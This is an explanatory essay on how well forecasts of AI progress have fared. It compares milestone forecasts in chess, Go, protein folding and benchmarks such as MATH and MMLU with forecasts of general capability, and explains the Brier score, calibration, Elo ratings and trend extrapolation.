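# Why forecasts of specific AI milestones fared differently from forecasts of general capability

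## The two kinds of forecast and how they are scored

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Researchers have made them since the 1950s, and governments, investors and AI companies now use them to estimate how long they have to prepare. Some forecasts are about milestones, which are specific achievements, such as beating the world chess champion, that people can check against criteria written in advance. Others are about general capability, which is competence across many kinds of tasks, including long tasks done without supervision.

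Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, made a forecast of each kind. In a 1957 talk, published with Allen Newell the next year, he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years "unless the rules bar it from competition" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Both deadlines passed without the predicted event. Anyone could see that no computer held the chess title in 1967, and that IBM's program Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It is much harder to say what would have made the second forecast true. Muehlhauser (2016), who read it in context for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that Simon expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, and doubted that Simon meant human-level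 AI.

Simon's chess forecast was thirty years too early, which is a reason for caution about the common view that forecasts of milestones have turned out better than forecasts of general capability. How do the two records differ once the misses and open cases are counted, and which features of a target explain the difference? What do the answers imply for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons? These capabilities could enable severe harm, and people will be unprepared if one arrives earlier than forecast.

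### From a chess match to all human work

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. For a chess match they can be short, because the rules of chess already determine who won. People still argued over Simon and Newell's prediction that a program would become world champion. Crocker (1997), in the mailing-list post *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, did not count Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, because IBM had built the program specifically to beat him and Crocker thought it would probably have been eliminated in the preliminary rounds of the actual championship. Deep Blue beat the champion in a separate match, which is not quite the same as becoming world champion.

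A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that determines which answers are correct. To forecast a benchmark score, the forecaster still has to specify a deadline, which systems qualify, and what help they may use, such as web access or repeated attempts.

Forecasts about whether AI can do a job are harder to score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, suggests that planners should revise their assumptions once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. To turn this into a forecast question, someone would have to choose the projects, decide how often the system may fail and appoint a judge of the finished work. Two sensible people could make these choices so differently that their questions would resolve years apart.

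The broadest target in common use is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term in surveys of AI researchers for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. No test covers every task, and it is also unclear which date should count as the arrival of a capability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is used in ordinary products, and when it has measurable effects on society. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They point out that a researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

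People who write forecast questions have found ways around the problem. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a checklist in *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The checklist requires a single unified software system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges are told to ask difficult questions and participants can send text, images and audio. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute instead left the decision to one person, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Another Metaculus question, which resolved to no, was only whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI.

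All these methods replace general capability with something narrower so that the question can be settled. As a result, the answer may come early. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from expert surveys with broader definitions, since a narrower target is easier to reach.

### The forms forecasts take, and who makes them

Simon gave dates without probabilities. With such a date, it is unclear whether the forecaster meant a best guess or a deadline by which the event was nearly certain, and the error can be measured only in years. A probability by a date, such as "30% by the end of 2030", removes that ambiguity.

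A full distribution spreads probability over all possible dates, so a reader can find the probability for any of them. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters had a median of November 2030 for general AI, with a quarter of the probability before March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036.

Other forecasters fix the date and predict a score. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result 72.6%. Forecasts in this form show how large the error was, whereas a yes-or-no question about passing 70% on OSWorld would have shown only that the result was above 70%.

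Lead time, the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns, varies widely. Epoch AI's respondents looked ahead a year or less, while Simon looked ahead ten years in one forecast and twenty in another. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 24 years ahead. Forecasts of milestones tend to have shorter lead times than forecasts of general capability, so some of the difference between the two records may come from lead time rather than from what was being forecast.

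The researchers who answer surveys know the technology, but few have practice making numerical forecasts. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on mostly political and economic questions, have that practice but usually lack the technical knowledge. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for weighting either kind of expertise more heavily in forecasts of AGI. Forecasting platforms pool estimates from anyone who joins, and about 1,900 people contributed to the general AI question. Company leaders can see unreleased systems, but they also have products to sell.

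Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared different groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months. However, this ranking comes from one period of fast progress, and any such period makes the people who were most optimistic at its start look better.

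### The Brier score and calibration

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for forecasts of rain at the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, sets out, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

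$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* is the probability that the forecaster gave to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 10% to an event that then happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and someone who gives it 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the event does not happen, the same two forecasts score 0.01 and 0.36. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Brier's original version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 and its values were twice as large. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, lists published scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public on a set of real-world questions.

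Squaring the error gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and states *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*. With a belief of 60%, stating 60% has an expected score of 0.24, while stating 100% has one of 0.40. Brier wanted this property because forecasters could do well under other scoring systems by stating something they did not believe. Under his, a forecaster who stated only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself".

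A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occur. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found that it rained only about half the time after forecasts of 80% or more, so the forecaster needed to adjust the scale. A forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. To get a low Brier score, a forecaster must be well calibrated and also give probabilities near 0% on dry days and near 100% on rainy ones.

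A single outcome cannot show whether someone is well calibrated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025. Those forecasts get Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible. But a perfectly calibrated person who makes forty forecasts at 2.3% should expect about one of the events to happen. One surprise is reason to suspect a bias, but establishing it takes a run of surprises in the same direction.

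Calibration is hard to judge from a few resolved questions, and forecasters of AI seldom have many. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers two tasks in each of five fields, including video and mathematics: one that it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that it gives a 20% chance. Good calibration would mean success on about four of the five easier tasks. But if the outcomes were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still see all five succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so five successes would be weak evidence of excessive caution. The outcomes are also unlikely to be independent, because one new training method can bring several achievements within reach in the same year. Ten questions may then provide little more evidence than three or four. Even the 50-round evaluation in *Foresight Arena* has only marginal statistical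 power for telling forecasters apart in the usual range of scores.

### Forecasts without an outcome

A forecast is unresolved if its outcome is not yet known, because its date has not come or its event has not happened. The formula then has no *o*, so the forecast cannot be scored. Most forecasts of general capability are unresolved. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts first among the obstacles to judging calibration on AGI, a single event that had not occurred when they wrote. Metaculus opened its general AI question in August 2020 and scheduled it to close in December 2199. Shorter-term questions are adding resolved forecasts slowly. When the Forecasting Research Institute published its first results, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the next group resolves in 2030.

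The wait also biases the existing record. Until general capability arrives, only forecasts that put it too early can be proven wrong. Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any work a person can do ran out in 1980, but a forecast of high-level machine intelligence for 2100 can't be shown to be too late until the machines exist. The known failures are therefore all optimistic forecasts, and counting them would make forecasts of general capability look more over-optimistic, as a class, than they may prove to be.

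A forecast that gives a probability distribution over dates can be partly scored early, because its earliest dates pass first. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive by 10 October 2026. The question was still open in early December 2026. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast for that October date, the 25% gets a Brier score of 0.0625, which is good but doesn't test the median. The median was April 2030 both times, although that date had gone from five years away to a little over three.

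A forecaster's accuracy on resolved milestone questions is at best weak evidence about the same person's long-range forecasts of general capability. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. This evidence is indirect, because those beliefs concern catastrophe rather than the date of AGI. Sarma and colleagues add, more generally, that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will score above 90% on a named exam by a given year, but badly calibrated on when systems will reach human-level general intelligence.

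## Chess, Go and protein folding: forecasting from a measured series

When Simon predicted a computer chess champion in 1957, nobody could measure how far away that was. By the 1970s chess programs had ratings on the same scale as human players. Go programs later acquired ranks, and since 1994 a regular contest has scored predictions of protein shapes. With a series of such measurements, a forecaster can estimate the time left by dividing the distance to the target by the speed at which it is shrinking. This method, called trend extrapolation, assumes that the series will continue at its past rate. In chess it produced one date that was right to within a year and another that was five years off. In Go and protein folding, the event came before the forecast date.

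### From a rating gap to a date

Chess ratings come from a system that Arpad Elo designed for the US Chess Federation and that the international federation adopted around 1971. At its core is a formula for a player's expected score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\text{gap}/400}}$$

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. When two players have equal ratings, the gap is zero and each has an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has a gap of −200 and an expected score of about 0.76, while a player rated 400 points below has an expected score of 1/11, or about 0.09. Players gain points when they score more than expected and lose points when they score less. Masters have ratings of 2200 or more, grandmasters of about 2500 or more, and very few people have passed 2800.

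The formula uses only differences between ratings, so a program has to play rated humans before anyone can compare its rating with theirs. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan counts at most a few hundred such games from notable matches under tournament conditions over forty years, with perhaps a dozen for any one version of a machine. The US federation calls a rating based on 25 or fewer games provisional.

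Suppose the champion has a rating of 2800, the best program has 2400, and programs have been gaining 40 points a year while the champion's rating stays the same. The 400-point gap closes in 400/40 = 10 years. If the true gain is a third lower, at 26.7 points a year, the wait is 15 years, and if it is a third higher, at 53.3, the wait is seven and a half. The same size of error moves the date five years later or two and a half years earlier because the yearly gain is in the denominator. A 100-point error in the program's current rating moves the date by two and a half years. If the yearly gain is close to zero, the calculation gives an absurdly distant date or none at all.

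Extrapolating the ratings gives the year in which the program draws level with the champion, but the champion may first lose a match in a different year. A program rated 100 points lower has an expected score of 0.36 per game, so it has a real chance of winning a short match a few years early. The first win could also come later, because at equal ratings the program is as likely to lose a match as to win it.

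### Chess forecasts with and without the ratings

Simon and Newell had no measured rate of improvement to project forward. Besides the chess champion, they predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. The passages in Conversable Economist show that they based these predictions on one program that could learn to tell two printed characters apart, another that found proofs of theorems, a third that composed in the style of Palestrina, and a fourth that designed small electric motors. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few". They showed that machines could do such things, but not how fast machines were improving. In chess there was hardly anything to measure, since programs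 could not reliably follow the rules until 1958.

The next well-known forecast led to a bet. At a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh in August 1968, the Stanford professor John McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, and remarked that within ten years a program would be able to beat Levy. According to Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982), Levy offered to bet £500 that this was wrong, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half. The best program of the time was about as strong as an average tournament player, with a rating of roughly 1500, and Levy's rating was soon 2380. Closing that gap in ten years would have taken almost 90 points a year. Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Regan's list of matches shows that Deep Thought, a machine built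 by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat Levy four games to nil in 1989, so McCarthy's forecast was about 11 years too early.

Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, gave a series of ratings for the best chess programs, which rose from just above 1600 in 1974 to around 1850 in 1978 and 2203 in September 1983, or about 66 points a year. The individual ratings were uncertain. With Chess 4.7 at 1850 and Levy at 2380, the Elo formula predicts about a quarter of a point for the program over six games, but it scored one and a half in their match. Regan later rated both sides from the quality of their moves alone and put Chess 4.7 at 2120, give or take 490. The best programs had already beaten some grandmasters at blitz, a very fast form of chess, and Levy concluded that they would eventually challenge world champions in tournament games, but gave no date. He did predict that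 a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game by 1994, and one did in 1988. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top human player.

Programmers also knew why the ratings were rising. A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. Each additional half-move, or ply, multiplies the number of positions by about 38, or by about six if the program skips lines that cannot affect its choice. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built Deep Thought, reported in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that every extra ply had added about 200 rating points since the 1970s. A machine six times faster could therefore search one ply deeper and gain about 200 points, so forecasting chess ratings became largely a matter of forecasting hardware. The rule fits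 the long record surprisingly well. Moravec (1998) reports in *ROBOT* that ratings rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. Ten million is almost exactly six to the ninth power, so the rule predicts a gain of nine plies and 1,800 points. The actual gain was about 1,900. Part of that agreement must be luck, because Moravec also credits better ideas, opening libraries and scoring of positions.

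Hsu and colleagues applied the rule to their next machine, which they planned to make 1,000 times faster than Deep Thought. That speedup was worth nearly four plies, or about 800 rating points. Added to Deep Thought's rating of about 2600, this gave 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's best rating. A player with that advantage can expect 95% of the points in a match. The team thought the new machine, with other planned improvements, would beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992".

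Other people read the same kind of evidence differently. In early experiments, Ken Thompson had played versions of the program Belle against each other at different search depths and found the steady gain of 200 points per ply, but a follow-up found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. Hans Berliner's group, also at Carnegie Mellon, ran its own experiments and concluded in 1990 that searching deeper without adding chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Regan judges that the eventual result fell between the two projections.

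Kasparov made his forecasts without using ratings. Asked in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way". Ten months later, Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. In a 1989 interview, translated in *Chess and Computers*, Kasparov called the idea of a computer world champion "Ridiculous!" Told of a planned machine that would examine a billion positions a second, he granted that it might beat ordinary grandmasters but said it would not beat him or Karpov.

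In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the simplest method. He extended the rise in chess program ratings, about 45 points a year, to the level of the best human players, which gave a date of 1998. IBM's Deep Blue, built by members of the Deep Thought team, lost to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

| Forecast | Used the rating series? | Date given | What happened | Error |
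|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a program is world champion | No | By 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| McCarthy, 1968: a program can beat Levy | No | By 1978 | 1989 | 11 years too early |
| Kasparov, 1988: no program beats a grandmaster before 2000 | No | 2000 or later | 1988 | At least 11 years too late |
| Kurzweil, 1990: a program beats the champion | Yes | 1998 | 1997 | 1 year too late |
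| Hsu and colleagues, 1990: their machine beats the champion | Yes, with a rule for hardware | Perhaps 1992 | 1997 | 5 years too early |

The errors are clearly smaller where the forecaster used ratings. But there are only five forecasts, people remember Kurzweil's partly because it was right, and the lead times differ. Hsu and colleagues were looking about two years ahead, and the win took almost seven. Proportionally, that is not much better than Simon and Newell, who predicted ten years for a win that took forty, although "perhaps as soon as" is a weaker commitment than a deadline. Much of the delay came from the engineering schedule, which a rule relating speed to strength cannot predict. According to Hsu's slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, work on the new chip was in full swing only from 1992, and the first release came in 1995.

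The strength also appears to have been overestimated, since the match does not support a rating of 3400. Under the formula, Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to an advantage of 58 points, not 500. Its score of 2 out of 6 a year earlier corresponds to a deficit of 120. These numbers are rough because six games are far too few to measure a rating precisely.

The extrapolation was sensitive to the choice of years. Extending the trend in Levy's figures for 1974 to 1983 to 2900, the rating Hsu and colleagues implicitly gave for Kasparov's record, gives 1994. Between September 1983 and the summer of 1990, the best rating rose from 2203 to 2552, or 51 points a year. Continuing from 2552 at that slower pace gives the spring of 1997. This result shouldn't be given much weight, because a slightly different starting rating or target would move the date by a year or more. It does illustrate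 the arithmetic of the worked example in a real case, where the slope is about a quarter lower and the date is three years later.

The date when computers overtook humans at chess also depends on what counts as overtaking. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, by the research group AI Impacts, points out that beating Kasparov in 1997 did not make Deep Blue the higher-rated player. AI Impacts uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, which is based on tests on standard hardware and on which the best program passed the best human only in 2006. Regan's estimates, based on the moves played, put Deep Blue at 2850 in the 1997 match and Kasparov at 2585, far below his usual level, though both figures have error margins of around 200 points. A forecaster with a perfect model of ratings could therefore still have missed the date of Deep Blue's win by several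 years. Kurzweil's forecast succeeded partly because IBM built a special machine and Kasparov played poorly in the match.

### Go: a decade that lasted two years

Go players have grades instead of a single number. Beginners work down through the kyu grades to first kyu, then up through the dan grades. One grade corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, which the weaker player gets on the board before play starts. For a long time there was little data to plot on this scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites a warning from the programmer David Fotland that the early data are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so did not get ratings.

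The little data available showed slow progress in Go. In 1984 Levy predicted that no program would play Go above beginner level by 1994. Pascutto, in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, writes that even by 2006 the best programs were only about as strong as an average amateur. The technique that worked in chess did not work in Go, because Go has many more legal moves and nobody had found a quick way to score a position. Chess programs could do this by counting pieces.

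In 2006 programmers got around the scoring problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many random games from a position and uses the share of wins as the score. It then plays more games from the moves that did well. Using this method and regularly playing people on internet servers, the best programs improved by roughly one amateur grade a year. In March 2014 Crazy Stone, a program by Rémi Coulom, one of the method's inventors, beat a top professional after receiving a four-stone handicap. Asked when a machine would win without a handicap, Coulom guessed maybe ten years, but said he didn't like making predictions.

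The trend implied an earlier date than Coulom's forecast. Four stones at one grade a year would have put parity around 2018. Coulom had good reasons for caution, since the last few grades might have been harder than the earlier ones, and he knew the programs' weaknesses better than anyone. But DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014, was already working on its own program, AlphaGo. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. In March 2016, about two years after Coulom's ten-year forecast, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one, as Science News reported in *Year in review* (2016).

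AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks. One proposed promising moves and the other estimated who was winning, so the program did not have to rely on random games alone. DeepMind trained the networks first on games between strong humans and then on games the program played against itself. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo won 99.8% of games against other Go programs. That is an advantage of more than 1,000 Elo points if the Elo formula holds at such extremes, but AlphaGo lost so few games that one more or one fewer loss would change the estimate considerably.

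In 2016, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage examined whether AlphaGo's success could have been predicted. Compared with the reported performance of earlier programs, AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. But small teams with modest computers had built those programs, while DeepMind had a large team, more data and far more hardware. Brundage argued that people should have expected some improvement beyond the old trend once someone devoted such resources to the problem. It was not obvious whether AlphaGo was ahead of a trend adjusted for effort, partly because hardly anyone was modelling such trends rigorously.

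The relation between hardware and strength limits this argument. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) describes a graph of AlphaGo's rating against its hardware, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only about linear growth in rating, or less. Chess followed the same pattern, where each sixfold increase in speed added a fixed 200 points. A company can skip several years of hardware progress by buying more machines, but each further step costs a multiple of the one before. So spending alone probably explains a lead of a few years more easily than a lead of 1,000 points. The rest has to come from the new networks, which a forecaster in 2014 would have had to guess at.

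### Protein folding: a blind contest and a broken trend

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists wanted to predict it from the sequence of amino acids. They had an unusually good test of such predictions in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years. Organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have just determined or expect to determine soon. Teams submit their predictions before the shapes are public, so they cannot adjust their methods to the answers. In the crystallographers' mailing-list thread *alpha-Fold 2?*, one contributor mentions cases from 2020 in which the experimenters had been too optimistic and needed the submitted predictions to finish their own structures.

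The main score is the global distance test, or GDT_TS. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and count the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

If a prediction has 40% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores 75. A stricter version, GDT_HA, uses limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If 16% of the amino acids in the example are within 0.5 ångströms, the same prediction scores 54.

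For about ten years before 2012, the best scores on the hardest proteins, those without a known relative to copy from, hardly changed. A straight line fitted to that decade would have been almost flat, so any date it gave for a solution would have been meaningless. Then groups learned to use evolutionary records. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so a program can work out which parts of the chain are in contact by comparing related proteins from many species. The gain was barely visible in 2014 but substantial in 2016, when some groups were also using deep neural networks to clean up these signals. The winning score on the hardest proteins in 2016 was still only about 40.

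DeepMind entered in 2018 with AlphaFold and raised the score to just under 60. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed in the same round, calculated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that AlphaFold had advanced about 1.8 times as much as the average improvement per round between 2012 and 2016, or "two CASPs in one". The runner-up's advance almost exactly matched that average. Much of AlphaFold's lead came from predicting a range of probable distances between amino acids, while most groups predicted only whether they touched. Two academic groups had each found part of the improvement, one by predicting distances and the other with better folding software, but they were competing and did not combine their work. AlQuraishi thought that without DeepMind the field might have combined these improvements by 2020.

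AlQuraishi then extrapolated the trend, as Kurzweil had done in chess. If it continued from AlphaFold's new level, the average score would reach about 85 in two more rounds, in 2022, and the problem could be called solved as far as the overall shape was concerned. AlQuraishi warned that the trend rested on very few rounds, that the difficulty of the proteins varied, and that there was "no real reason" to expect the trend to continue without new ideas. AlQuraishi also suspected that people had left the meeting too optimistic, since the entry of a company like DeepMind into the field was a one-time event.

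In November 2020 the second version of AlphaFold reached a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins, 25 points above the next best entry, according to a *Science* report quoted in *alpha-Fold 2?* (2020). DeepMind had largely rebuilt the system, and the new network produced the three-dimensional structure directly. The projection was one round, or two years, too late. It implied a score in the low seventies for 2020, halfway to 85. The next best team scored 62, well below that, so a forecast for the field as a whole would have been too optimistic if DeepMind had stayed out.

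Specialists were surprised even with advance notice. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi recalls hearing that DeepMind would declare protein folding solved and assuming this meant a median score of around 80. The structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan called the result "a stunning advance on the protein folding problem".

The word "solved" needs some qualification, and AlQuraishi had set out most of the reasons two years earlier. GDT_TS measures whether the overall shape is right. A prediction can score well and still be wrong in the few places that matter to a biologist, such as the site where a drug binds or the spot that a mutation changes. On the stricter GDT_HA, the field had been much further from a solution in 2018. A high score also doesn't explain how a protein folds or describe how it moves and changes shape as it works. Most of the contest concerned single proteins, but many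 proteins work in groups. One crystallographer on the mailing list found the result really impressive but thought "nearly on par" with experiment was a better description than "on par". The score had made the milestone easy to date, but forecasting a score of 85 didn't mean forecasting faster drug discovery.

### What bends the line

All three fields had long periods in which extrapolating a straight line would have worked. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that improvements tended to be small and to form a fairly smooth curve over the years, and that better algorithms contributed between half as much and about as much as better hardware. Chess progressed smoothly throughout. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump worth ten years or more of ordinary progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was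 worth four years, and it was partly an artefact, because a much stronger program took over the top of the list at the same time as the association that runs it moved some programs to faster computers. Forecasters who extrapolate from a series therefore need to check that the method of measurement stayed the same.

Progress in Go and protein folding sped up sharply because of new methods (random playouts in 2006, evolutionary signals in the early 2010s, neural networks after that) and because a rich company entered fields where small groups had been working. The two causes are hard to separate. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement in 2018 came from a few simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering, but also thought that the team would probably not have found the ideas without the people and computers to try many alternatives quickly.

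Funding also depends on the trend. IBM became interested in chess after machines had beaten two respected grandmasters and the championship seemed within reach. DeepMind took up Go when programs were already beating professionals with a handicap, and protein folding when scores had begun to rise after a flat decade. If visible progress attracts investment, progress is most likely to speed up when the target is close, and extrapolations made at that point will tend to give dates that are too late. Three cases are too few to establish this as a rule, and chess is a partial exception, because IBM funded the work and still won five years later than its engineers had hoped.

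Brundage proposed making forecasts conditional, with a range of likely progress for different amounts of effort, data and hardware. For Go in 2014, this would have meant at least two dates, one for hobbyists and small university groups and another for a company willing to use far more computers than anyone had tried. The hardware part of such a forecast can use measured relations like the 200 points per ply. The rest is a judgement about whether someone will pay for the attempt and whether a better method exists, which neither the Elo scale nor GDT measures.

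## Exams and benchmarks: why scores rose faster than forecast

Around 2020, researchers began testing language models on school exams and competition problems, which gave forecasters new series of scores to work with. Unlike chess ratings, which can keep rising, exam scores cannot exceed 100%, and this limit matters for extrapolation. Most forecasters expected the scores to rise more slowly than they did, and some were wrong by years. Part of the error came from the curved path that scores follow toward 100%. More of it came from underestimating how fast models would move along that curve, and from single new models that multiplied a score between the forecast and its deadline.

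### The S-shaped path of a score

If a benchmark has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, a graph of scores over time looks like a stretched S even when models improve at a steady rate. Early models solve only the easiest problems, so scores barely rise. Scores climb quickly once models begin to solve the medium problems, then level off when only the hardest are left. Near the top, the benchmark becomes saturated, meaning the best systems score too similarly for it to distinguish between them.

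Log-odds turn this curve into a straight line. If *p* is the share of problems that a system solves, then

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 2% has −3.89 and a score of 98% has 3.89. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, which is close to the 0.81 added by going from 10% to 20%. Going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20, although it is the same two-point gain as going from 2% to 4%.

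A score that starts at 2% and gains 0.8 in log-odds every year reaches 4% after one year, then 9%, 18%, 33%, 53%, 71%, 85% and 92% in the following years. A forecaster who sees the first year's gain of a little over two points and adds the same number of points each year expects about 21% after eight years instead of 92%. Near the top, the same method overestimates the score, since repeating the seventh year's gain of 13 points would give 98% in the eighth year.

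The log-odds transform has limits. Guessing alone scores 25% on an exam with four choices per question, so forecasters have to correct for guessing before converting scores. Flawed questions can put the real ceiling below 100%. Very low scores are imprecise. On a benchmark of 300 problems, 2% is six correct answers, and three more would raise the log-odds by 0.42, about half a year's progress in the example. Forecasters also can't use log-odds alone to predict how fast models will improve.

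### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 there was little reason to think that AI forecasters were too cautious. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

The next month Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, with no answer choices given. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, from high-school to professional level. Of the other two benchmarks, one tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos, and the other whether they could classify images altered to fool them. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform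 Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark.

The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The benchmark's developers had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and thought that substantial progress would need better algorithms. The Hypermind forecasters expected 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, close to the forecast for 2025. It was 69.6% a year later (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*) and 94.8% at the start of 2025.

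These forecasters expected annual gains of about 6, 8, 10 and 21 points. In log-odds, that is close to a straight line, rising by 0.67 a year on average. They were roughly right about the shape of the curve but underestimated how fast the score would rise. In log-odds, the actual score rose by 2.6 in the first year, about as much as the forecasters had expected in four, and by about 1.6 a year on average up to the start of 2025.

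Nearly all of the first year's gain came on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, when Google published results from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. The best score rose from about 7% to about 50%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

This jump was possible partly because few people had worked on MATH. Only a couple of models had published scores in 2021, and none came from having a model reason step by step many times and taking its most common answer. Scores had risen quickly earlier on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's introduction. A low score on a new benchmark may mean that the problems are hard or that few people have worked on them.

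On MMLU, the result for June 2022 was 67.5%, against a forecast of 57.1%. The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Video recognition came out slightly ahead of the forecast, at 75.3% against 73.0%, and recognition of altered images fell short, at 66.6% against 70.4%. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain some of the overconfidence. It can't explain all of it, because Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, who had no such limit and gave about a 25% chance of a MATH score above 50% in 2026.

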